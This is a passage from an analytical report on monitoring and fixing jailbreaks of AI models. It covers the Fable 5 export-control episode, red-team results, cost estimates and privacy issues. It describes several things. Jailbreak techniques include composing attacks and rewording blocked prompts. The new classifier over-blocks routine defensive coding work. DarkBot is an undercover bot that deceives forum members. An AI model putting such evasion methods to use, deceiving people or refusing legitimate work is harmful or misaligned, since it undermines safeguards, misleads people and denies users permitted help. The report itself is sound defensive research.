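Anthropic may already have known about the findings. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials about the capabilities of leading models in general. Anthropic's 12 June statement describes every potential jailbreak disclosed to it so far as benign or minor, which is compatible with the company having received the report and not considered it urgent.

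The public claims may have influenced the government too. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, reports from Amazon and an unnamed researcher had alarmed the administration, which reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could as well.

Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, who believes she was the only outside expert to have read it at the time. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that the research did not show a jailbreak, because defenders fix code and test the repairs every day. She adds that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence.

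More than a hundred security experts, by Techzine's count, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They wrote that people could reproduce the findings with other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

Anthropic's own tests supported them. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but the government seems to have accepted it. James reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (2026) that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls after testing confirmed that weaker models could do the same.

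Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) confirms that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

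The new classifier blocks the reported technique, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This made Fable 5 less useful to defenders, as Moussouris had predicted. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

### Why the episode lasted so long

Detection took at most three days, since Fable 5 launched on 9 June and the government acted on 12 June. Confirmation and repair took the next 18 days. Anthropic has not published when it began and finished training the classifier, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how long each step took.

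Most of the delay probably came from the dispute over severity. On 12 June, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Testing later confirmed this, and the government then lifted the controls. Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to decide how to respond, even though the most important fact about the technique's severity was available on the first day.

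The research involved several categories in Anthropic's later guide to the classifiers, from fixing known flaws, which the classifiers should allow, to generating exploits, which they should block. A script that tests a fix may have to attempt the exploit, so Moussouris could consider it a defensive test while the government considered it an attack.

A technique that adds nothing to existing tools would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's severity scale. But the company had not published the scale by 12 June, and the government would not have had to follow it. An agreed scale could shorten similar disputes if both sides accepted the same tests of what other models can do.

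Politics may also have played a part, and a severity scale can't resolve a political conflict. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggests the solution might be an "attitude fix" by Anthropic. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had earlier named the company a supply-chain risk.

Faster monitoring of forums would have made almost no difference. The Amazon researchers' findings came from a partner and reached the government privately, so there was no public post to detect. Pliny's claim was public, and a system that polled hourly might have caught it within half an hour, but Anthropic and the press learned of it quickly anyway. Even detection two days sooner would not have shortened the 18 days of confirmation and repair.

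This is a single, unusual case. Governments rarely intervene over a jailbreak, and a developer that can decide for itself what to fix might confirm an attack in hours. The suspension also stopped people from using the technique on Fable 5 long before the new classifier was ready. If the technique worked from launch, Fable 5 was exposed to it for a little over three days, rather than the 22 days between launch and its return.

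Blocking the technique helped get Fable 5 back into use, but it may have had little effect on attackers because the capability remained available. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. Attackers could also use one of the other models that had reproduced the results.

### Anthropic's response programme

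Anthropic announced its HackerOne programme and round-the-clock monitoring team together with Fable 5's return. Round-the-clock staffing mainly removes the wait for the office to open. If reports arrived at random times, a team working nine to five on weekdays would see them after about 15 hours on average, and a report sent just after five on a Friday would wait 64 hours. The delay matters when criminals are already using a jailbreak, but 15 hours is a small part of an 18-day process.

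The new team monitors attacks that people send to Anthropic, not those they post on Reddit or Discord. The company also uses open sources to detect misuse and could combine the two, but it responded to the June episode by improving solicited reporting. That choice makes sense because the report that caused the suspension came from professional researchers who were willing to share it. But someone who wants to sell a jailbreak or distrusts confidentiality agreements won't use the submission channel.

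Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards so officials can test them independently. It will give the government early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. These measures could prevent a repeat of June, when the government acted before the two sides had examined the evidence together.

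For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It gives no deadline for that confirmation, the stage at which the June episode seems to have stalled. A provider could instead apply a temporary block while it investigates and remove the block if the attack turns out to be minor. This would shorten exposure, but users would get more mistaken refusals during the investigation.

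### What researchers have measured

PrompTrend claims that communities share attacks "weeks or months" before formal assessments include them, but this lead has not been measured. Gasmi and colleagues write that disclosure cycles "now unfold in days rather than months", also without measuring them. If security tests were updated that quickly too, a lead of months would be rare.

To measure the lead, researchers would need the date of each attack's first post and the date the developer first recorded the same technique in a test, a private report or its traffic. Suppose that someone posted an attack on 1 March and a published benchmark included it on 29 March. The community would be 28 days ahead of the benchmark, but at least ten days behind the developer if the developer's own testers had found the attack on 19 February. Only developers have records of when they first saw an attack, and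 they seldom publish them.

There also seems to be no systematic measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how long developers take to fix a jailbreak after someone posts it. Reports of individual cases show that fixes happen but usually lack dates. In August 2026 Willison described research on recovering the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks then stopped working, but the account Willison quotes from the researchers does not include how long this took. Three years earlier, Shen and colleagues sent their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, and only one had acknowledged the findings by the time the paper was submitted.

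Repair time depends on what the developer has to change. *JailbreaksOverTime* says, without giving measurements, that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest attacks because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. A separate classifier is faster to update, and the one in the paper retrained every week.

Even a classifier fix can take longer if the developer wants to avoid blocking legitimate work. Anthropic spent several weeks reducing false alarms from one of Fable 5's biology classifiers. The company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts for comments, created new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Anthropic did this to help ordinary users, not to stop an urgent attack, so it doesn't show how fast the company could respond in an emergency.

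Software security has much better records. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) examines 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days to fix a reported flaw. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Attackers are much faster. Among flaws added to a list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, the median delay from publication to listing was two to five days in each year since 2022.

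Companies can safely take months to fix a software flaw if the finder keeps it secret until the fix is ready. A jailbreak on a forum is already public when the monitor finds it, so attackers can use it while the developer confirms and fixes it. A private report to the developer can avoid this exposure even if it arrives later than a forum post would have.

Finding attacks faster can also create a backlog. The same software study found that most flaws reported in bulk remained unfixed, and warned that companies could receive more findings than they can fix. If a jailbreak monitor confirmed ten attacks a day and engineers could fix eight, 60 would be waiting after 30 days. Reading the forums more often would then only lengthen the queue, unless one fix dealt with many attacks.

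### Fixes that do not last

An attack can remain usable after the date of its fix. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, but slight rewording made the best of them much more effective again. A monitor that retested only the exact prompts would have recorded a considerable improvement and missed that attackers could still succeed by changing a few words.

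More recent tests suggest the same problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online communities. The researchers expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they usually wrote new versions that kept the underlying technique.

They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided set contained 385 that worked on Grok and 231 that worked on Gemini. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the tests did not include attacks that adapt to the model's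 replies.

The techniques were largely public, and according to Timm and colleagues, the defences that could have stopped them were too. The developers of Grok and Gemini therefore needed broader repairs more than earlier warning from a forum. Grok 4.5 resisted all the expert-guided attacks in biology, where ten had been universal on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

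## Cost, legal limits and side effects

Nobody seems to have published a cost comparison of public-discovery monitoring and periodic assessment. A rough estimate is still possible from PrompTrend's stated workload and the platforms' prices, which account for part of a monitor's costs. The other figures below are assumptions, and the estimate is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

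### What a monitor would cost

X charges half a cent for each post that software reads. If a quarter of the 2.1 million posts in PrompTrend's daily funnel came from X, reading them all would cost $2,625 a day, or almost $1 million a year. The monitor could instead use X's search, so that X would charge only for posts containing the monitor's keywords. If the search removed the same share of posts as PrompTrend's first filter does, about 10,750 would remain, and reading them would cost about $54 a day.

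Hourly checks add little to this bill, because X normally charges a customer only once for reading the same post several times in a day. Tracking an attack's popularity costs more. If the monitor reread 700 finds from each day (a quarter of PrompTrend's 2,800) daily for the next 30 days to count new reposts, it would make 21,000 reads a day, which would cost $105 a day. Recording how attacks spread on X would then cost about twice as much as finding them.

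Reddit no longer publishes a price for commercial use of its API. Its last public rate, announced in 2023, was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. *Reddit API Pricing 2026* (Bundzylo, 2026) calculates that reading 50,000 posts a month with their comments would cost about $12 at that rate. Reddit now sets the price by private contract, and the cost estimate in this report assumes $50,000 a year.

The cost of testing depends on the price of the target models. If each test uses 500 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 500 of output, and a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one test costs 0.9 cents. The 199,368 tests in the PrompTrend study would cost about $1,800 and take 5.5 hours at ten tests a second. With the four planned retests, the total would be about $9,000 and 28 hours.

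A full-scale monitor couldn't afford to treat every find this way, so the estimate assumes that it tries most finds only in their original wording:

| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts on X | 10,750 posts a day | $20,000 |
| Following posts on X | 21,000 repeat reads a day | $38,000 |
| Reddit contract | Assumed price | $50,000 |
| Filtering by a language model | 43,000 candidates a day; 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens each, at $1 and $5 per million | $16,000 |
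| First tests | 2,800 finds a day, original wording only, on nine models | $83,000 |
| Full tests | Ten finds a day, in 71 versions on nine models, with four retests | $105,000 |
| Analysts | 40 alerts a day, 15 minutes each, at $100 an hour | $365,000 |
| Engineer | One full-time post | $200,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $880,000** |

Nearly two thirds of the money goes to staff, yet the analysts see only 40 alerts a day. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,800 daily finds would take 233 hours a day, the work of 29 people.

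Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive the total is:

| Change | Total per year |
|---|---|
| Analysts cost $200 an hour | $1.2 million |
| The monitor pays to read all 525,000 X posts a day | $1.8 million |
| All language models cost ten times as much | $2.7 million |
| Every find gets the full tests and retests | $30 million |

The cost of monitoring therefore depends far more on which discovered attacks a team tests in full than on wages or platform fees. A team that based its monitor on PrompTrend's published protocol without limiting full tests would spend almost all its money testing attacks that probably don't work.

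### What testers cost

Most of the cost of red-teaming is testers' time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1 would cost $14,800. The cost per successful attack varies much more because it depends on how well protected the model is. Participants in Anthropic's public bounty found two narrow jailbreaks in an estimated 1,000 hours. If Anthropic had paid them at the same hourly rate, each jailbreak would have cost $100,000. The AI Security Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, or $1,200 per expert at that rate. FAR.AI put the cost of a reliable jailbreak below $300 for the weakest leading models.

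A bounty costs the developer less than hourly pay because participants aren't paid for failed attempts. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. If Anthropic had paid that much for each of its two narrow jailbreaks, the 1,000 hours would have cost it $50,000, and nearly all the participants would have earned nothing. The developer also has to pay staff to check the submissions, most of which may be worthless.

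Delaying a release to finish testing can cost more than the testing itself. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 million a day, a two-week delay would cost $14 million in revenue. Testing causes no delay if it runs alongside other launch preparations, or if the company launches before testing is finished, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Finding a problem after launch can also interrupt sales, as happened with Fable 5, so a provider that skipped testing to avoid a delay would be taking a financial risk as well as a safety risk.

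### Cost per new attack

A monitor's find is useful to a developer if it works on a current model, produces something the developer meant to block, and is new to the developer. No published study reports how many finds meet all three conditions, but this number largely determines whether monitoring is good value:

| New attacks found per year | Cost of each, at $880,000 a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | $88,000 |
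| 100 | $8,800 |
| 500 | $1,760 |

The monitor would have to find nine new attacks a year to match testers who spend $100,000 per attack found, and more than 700 to match testers who spend $1,200.

This seems to favour monitoring for well-protected models, where testers find little, although strong safeguards also stop most posted attacks, as the tests of public jailbreaks on Fable 5 showed. Both methods become more expensive per find as models improve, and there is no evidence on which method's cost rises faster.

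PrompTrend's dataset allows a very rough estimate of the yield. It contains 198 prompts collected over five months, or about 475 a year. If one in ten met all three conditions, a developer would learn of about 48 new attacks a year, and if one in 100 did, about five. A monitor that collected so few prompts would also cost less than $880,000, since it would need fewer tests and analysts.

These comparisons give equal weight to a trick for getting a rude joke and a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Finding one severe attack could justify a year of monitoring, and a developer might reasonably pay testers much more per attack if they found dangerous attacks that nobody posts. Costs should therefore be compared between attacks of similar severity, but nobody has the data to do this yet.

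### Who pays

A red team hired by one developer usually works on that developer's models and keeps the results confidential. A monitor can try each attack on many companies' models and warn all of them. If five developers share the $880,000 cost and the monitor finds 100 attacks, each new to two of them, they receive 200 useful warnings at $4,400 each. A single developer funding the monitor alone would pay $8,800 per warning if all 100 attacks were new to it.

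The saving from sharing depends on how well attacks transfer between models. If each attack worked on only one company's models, sharing would reduce each company's bill but not the cost per warning. Gasmi and colleagues' evidence that few attacks transfer is weak, so the saving could be much larger than in this example.

Sharing also gives developers a reason not to pay, because if the monitor warns every affected developer for free, each would prefer the others to fund it. The central government office that CNAS has proposed would avoid this problem by using public money. Cisco avoids it by charging customers for the guardrails it updates. An industry body could charge its members, but it would have to decide whether to warn developers outside the group. Not warning them about a dangerous jailbreak would put their users, and possibly other people, at risk.

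### What the platforms allow

A monitor needs permission to collect posts, and permission is becoming harder to get. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) gives Reddit's timetable. Reddit stopped accepting new requests for free access to its data interface on 31 October 2026. It set 13 November as the end date for RSS feeds, which let software check a page for new posts without logging in, because people were using them for large-scale scraping. In January 2027 it will start cutting off unregistered apps, and in March it will close public access for everyone except partners with written agreements.

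Eight weeks before announcing these dates, Reddit had said it would continue to support limited public access. A monitor that depends on a platform's goodwill can lose a major source at short notice. This is one reason the estimate above includes a full-time engineer.

Monitors may not be able to keep reading Reddit without an account either. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* that almost 59% of the site's daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, but that the company plans to make logging in the norm and will test this first outside the United States. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that the homepage will stay open to logged-out visitors. The homepage alone would be of little use to a monitor that needs to read whole threads in small communities.

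Other companies sell Reddit data without using Reddit's interface. Data365, which published Bundzylo's guide, charges from €300 a month. It is not affiliated with Reddit and tells customers they are responsible for complying with the law and Reddit's terms. A security company that bought data this way might pay less than it would for a contract with Reddit, but it would take on the legal risk.

X's half-cent price is for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). A commercial monitor would need an Enterprise plan, whose price X negotiates privately. The pay-per-use plan also has a monthly limit, which X's documentation gives as 3 million posts in one place and 2 million in another. The keyword search in the estimate would fit under either limit, but reading all 525,000 posts a day would exceed both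 within a week.

Discord bans automating ordinary user accounts, so monitoring a server requires a bot that its administrators have agreed to admit. Administrators of jailbreak-sharing servers have little reason to agree. PrompTrend reads only public servers about AI, which reduces this problem but also limits what it can find.

Reddit gives approved, non-commercial research projects free access to its data for up to a year. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes planned infrastructure for researchers to analyse this data while protecting users' privacy. A university could use such access to measure how early jailbreaks appear in public, but a permanent warning service could not rely on access that expires.

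### Privacy and deleted posts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who collects posts linked to identifiable people needs a legal basis, even if the posts are public. A monitor would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing its purpose against the interests of the people who wrote the posts. The GDPR's preamble lists network and information security as such an interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary. Collecting the text of a jailbreak is easier to justify on that basis than building a history of everything its author has posted.

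Some of the people who post on these platforms are children. Willkie's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for failing to protect children's data* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator found large numbers of under-13s on Reddit, which did not check users' ages until July 2025. PrompTrend collected its posts between January and May 2025, so its data may include some from children, and the researchers would have had no simple way to identify them.

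Gasmi and colleagues used consistent hashing to replace the sources of their posts with codes. The same username always produces the same code, so analysts can see that one account posted several times without seeing its name. This protection is limited. Someone who knew the method could apply it to a list of public usernames and look for matching codes, unless the calculation also used a secret key. The monitor also keeps the original wording of each attack, so anyone who searches for a distinctive sentence may find the post and its author.

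Stronger protection would mean discarding some of the information that makes monitoring socio-technical. A monitor could count how many accounts shared an attack and then delete the codes, but it could no longer identify accounts that carry attacks from one community to another. Alternatively, it could change the codes every month, which would allow short-term tracking but prevent long histories. Developers don't need names or codes to fix a model, so a monitor can leave both out of its warnings.

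Platforms also restrict what collectors may keep. In 2024 Reddit published a policy on the use of its public content. According to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024), companies that pay for Reddit data have to agree not to archive posts users have deleted or to build user identities for background checks. Bundzylo adds that Reddit recommends removing deleted users' data from copies within 48 hours.

This conflicts with PrompTrend's plan to keep the original text of every variant and retest it for 180 days. If the person who posted a jailbreak deleted it after ten days, the monitor would have to delete its copy too. The monitor might be able to keep its own description of the technique and write new test prompts from that. These would show whether the developer had fixed the underlying weakness, but not whether the original wording still worked.

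### Studying people who did not expect it

An ethics board exempted the PrompTrend study from full review because it used only publicly available data. Such exemptions are common for research on public posts, but a person who shares a prompt with a few hundred forum members may not expect a security company to store it, score it and send it to the developer whose rules it breaks. People expect more privacy on invitation-only servers, such as those in the 2023 study by Shen and colleagues.

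Asking everyone for consent would be impractical and would alert the people a monitor most wants to observe. The GDPR generally requires organisations to tell people that their data has been collected. Organisations are exempt where telling people would seriously impair the purpose of the collection, but an organisation that relies on this exemption must still protect those people, for example by publishing a general notice. A monitor could publish what it collects and how long it keeps the data without naming the communities it reads.

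DarkBot, the undercover system that asks questions in hacking forums, raises harder ethical issues because it deceives the people it studies. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* reports that it published 213 messages without being banned or explicitly accused of being a bot. The researchers designed it to imitate each forum's slang and tone and to treat such accusations as a threat to the conversation. They also designed it to avoid subjects such as violence and drugs, and to save nothing from threads that involved them.

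In a separate test, the bot's final filter blocked 85.6% of rule-breaking messages that had been rewritten in slang, so about one in seven got through. The researchers describe those messages as borderline. They had rejected a standard safety classifier because it treated most discussion of hacking as unsafe. An undercover monitor therefore needs looser safeguards than an ordinary chatbot, and it could encourage the activity it is supposed to observe.

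### Moving to private channels

People who know that defenders are reading a forum can go elsewhere, which is one reason the researchers built DarkBot. But undercover bots could make the problem worse, because forum members who suspect that a friendly newcomer is a security company's software may start to admit only people they already know.

It is uncertain how much monitoring contributes to users leaving public forums, because they also leave when a platform bans their community, as Reddit did to r/ChatGPTJailbreak, or when they want to sell an attack instead of sharing it. Researchers could measure the effect by tracking activity in forums before and after members learn of a monitor, and comparing the change with that in similar forums without one. No such comparison seems to exist for jailbreaks.

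The loss would also affect the independent researchers and small companies that read public forums themselves. It would raise the monitor's cost of finding each attack, because the staff and software would cost nearly as much as before. If half of 100 new attacks a year moved to private servers, the cost of finding each remaining attack would rise from $8,800 to $17,600.

A monitor can reduce this risk by reading without taking part and by not using what it finds to punish the people who posted it. It can't fully prevent the risk, though, because forum members can't easily tell which observers follow these practices.

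### A database of working attacks

Attackers already have access to the jailbreaks that a monitor finds on public forums, but the monitor adds information they would otherwise have to produce themselves. Its database would show which versions work on which models and how long they have kept working, so someone who stole it could skip the prompts that fail. The altered versions are also a danger because some may work where the public version does not.

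Red teams create the same hazard, and their secret attacks may be more dangerous than anything posted on a forum. However, a shared monitor has to send the attacks it finds to several companies, each of which could leak them. It would also hold attacks on all of those companies' models in one place.

Restricted access is the obvious protection. The monitor could publish the family and severity of an attack while giving the full text only to the affected developers. Outside researchers could study the database in an enclave, a controlled system where they can analyse data without taking a copy. ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026) prices an enclave for social-media research at $1,000 to set up each new user, plus $371 per user per month. Access for five researchers would cost about $27,000 in the first year, a small addition to the $880,000 estimate. An enclave for attack data might need stricter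 security and cost more.

An enclave protects against copying, but someone who reads a short prompt there can still remember it. The monitor could delete an attack once every affected developer has fixed it, but developers need old attacks to check that later models resist them. Storing old attacks with the affected developers instead of in the shared database would limit what a single thief could take.

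### Lawful researchers treated as suspects

A person may break a chatbot's rules out of curiosity, for research, for a bounty or to commit a crime, and the prompt can look identical in each case. IT Brew notes that breaking a model's usage policies can be safe and legal even though it makes other misuse easier. A monitor that ranks accounts by how many jailbreaks they spread would rank teachers, researchers and persistent hobbyists highly. The 28 accounts that kept refining prompts in the 2023 study would have been near the top, but their activity alone doesn't show whether they harmed anyone.

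A provider that used the list to suspend accounts could drive away people who might otherwise report attacks to it. An independent monitoring team that replays thousands of jailbreaks will also look like an attacker in the provider's traffic, and the provider may block its account unless the two have agreed on the tests beforehand.

Removing account names from alerts helps, because the provider can then use an alert to fix a weakness but not to suspend an account. The provider could still investigate individuals if its own traffic shows that they used an attack to cause harm. Clear legal protection would help researchers more. The EU Code's protection for independent evaluators may not cover a hobbyist who posts a jailbreak on Reddit. Providers could extend similar protection to anyone who tests only their own account, takes no one else's data and reports a dangerous find before publishing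 it. That would not cover someone who had already posted a jailbreak, so providers that want to learn from forums would need to promise separately not to punish people for the posts alone.
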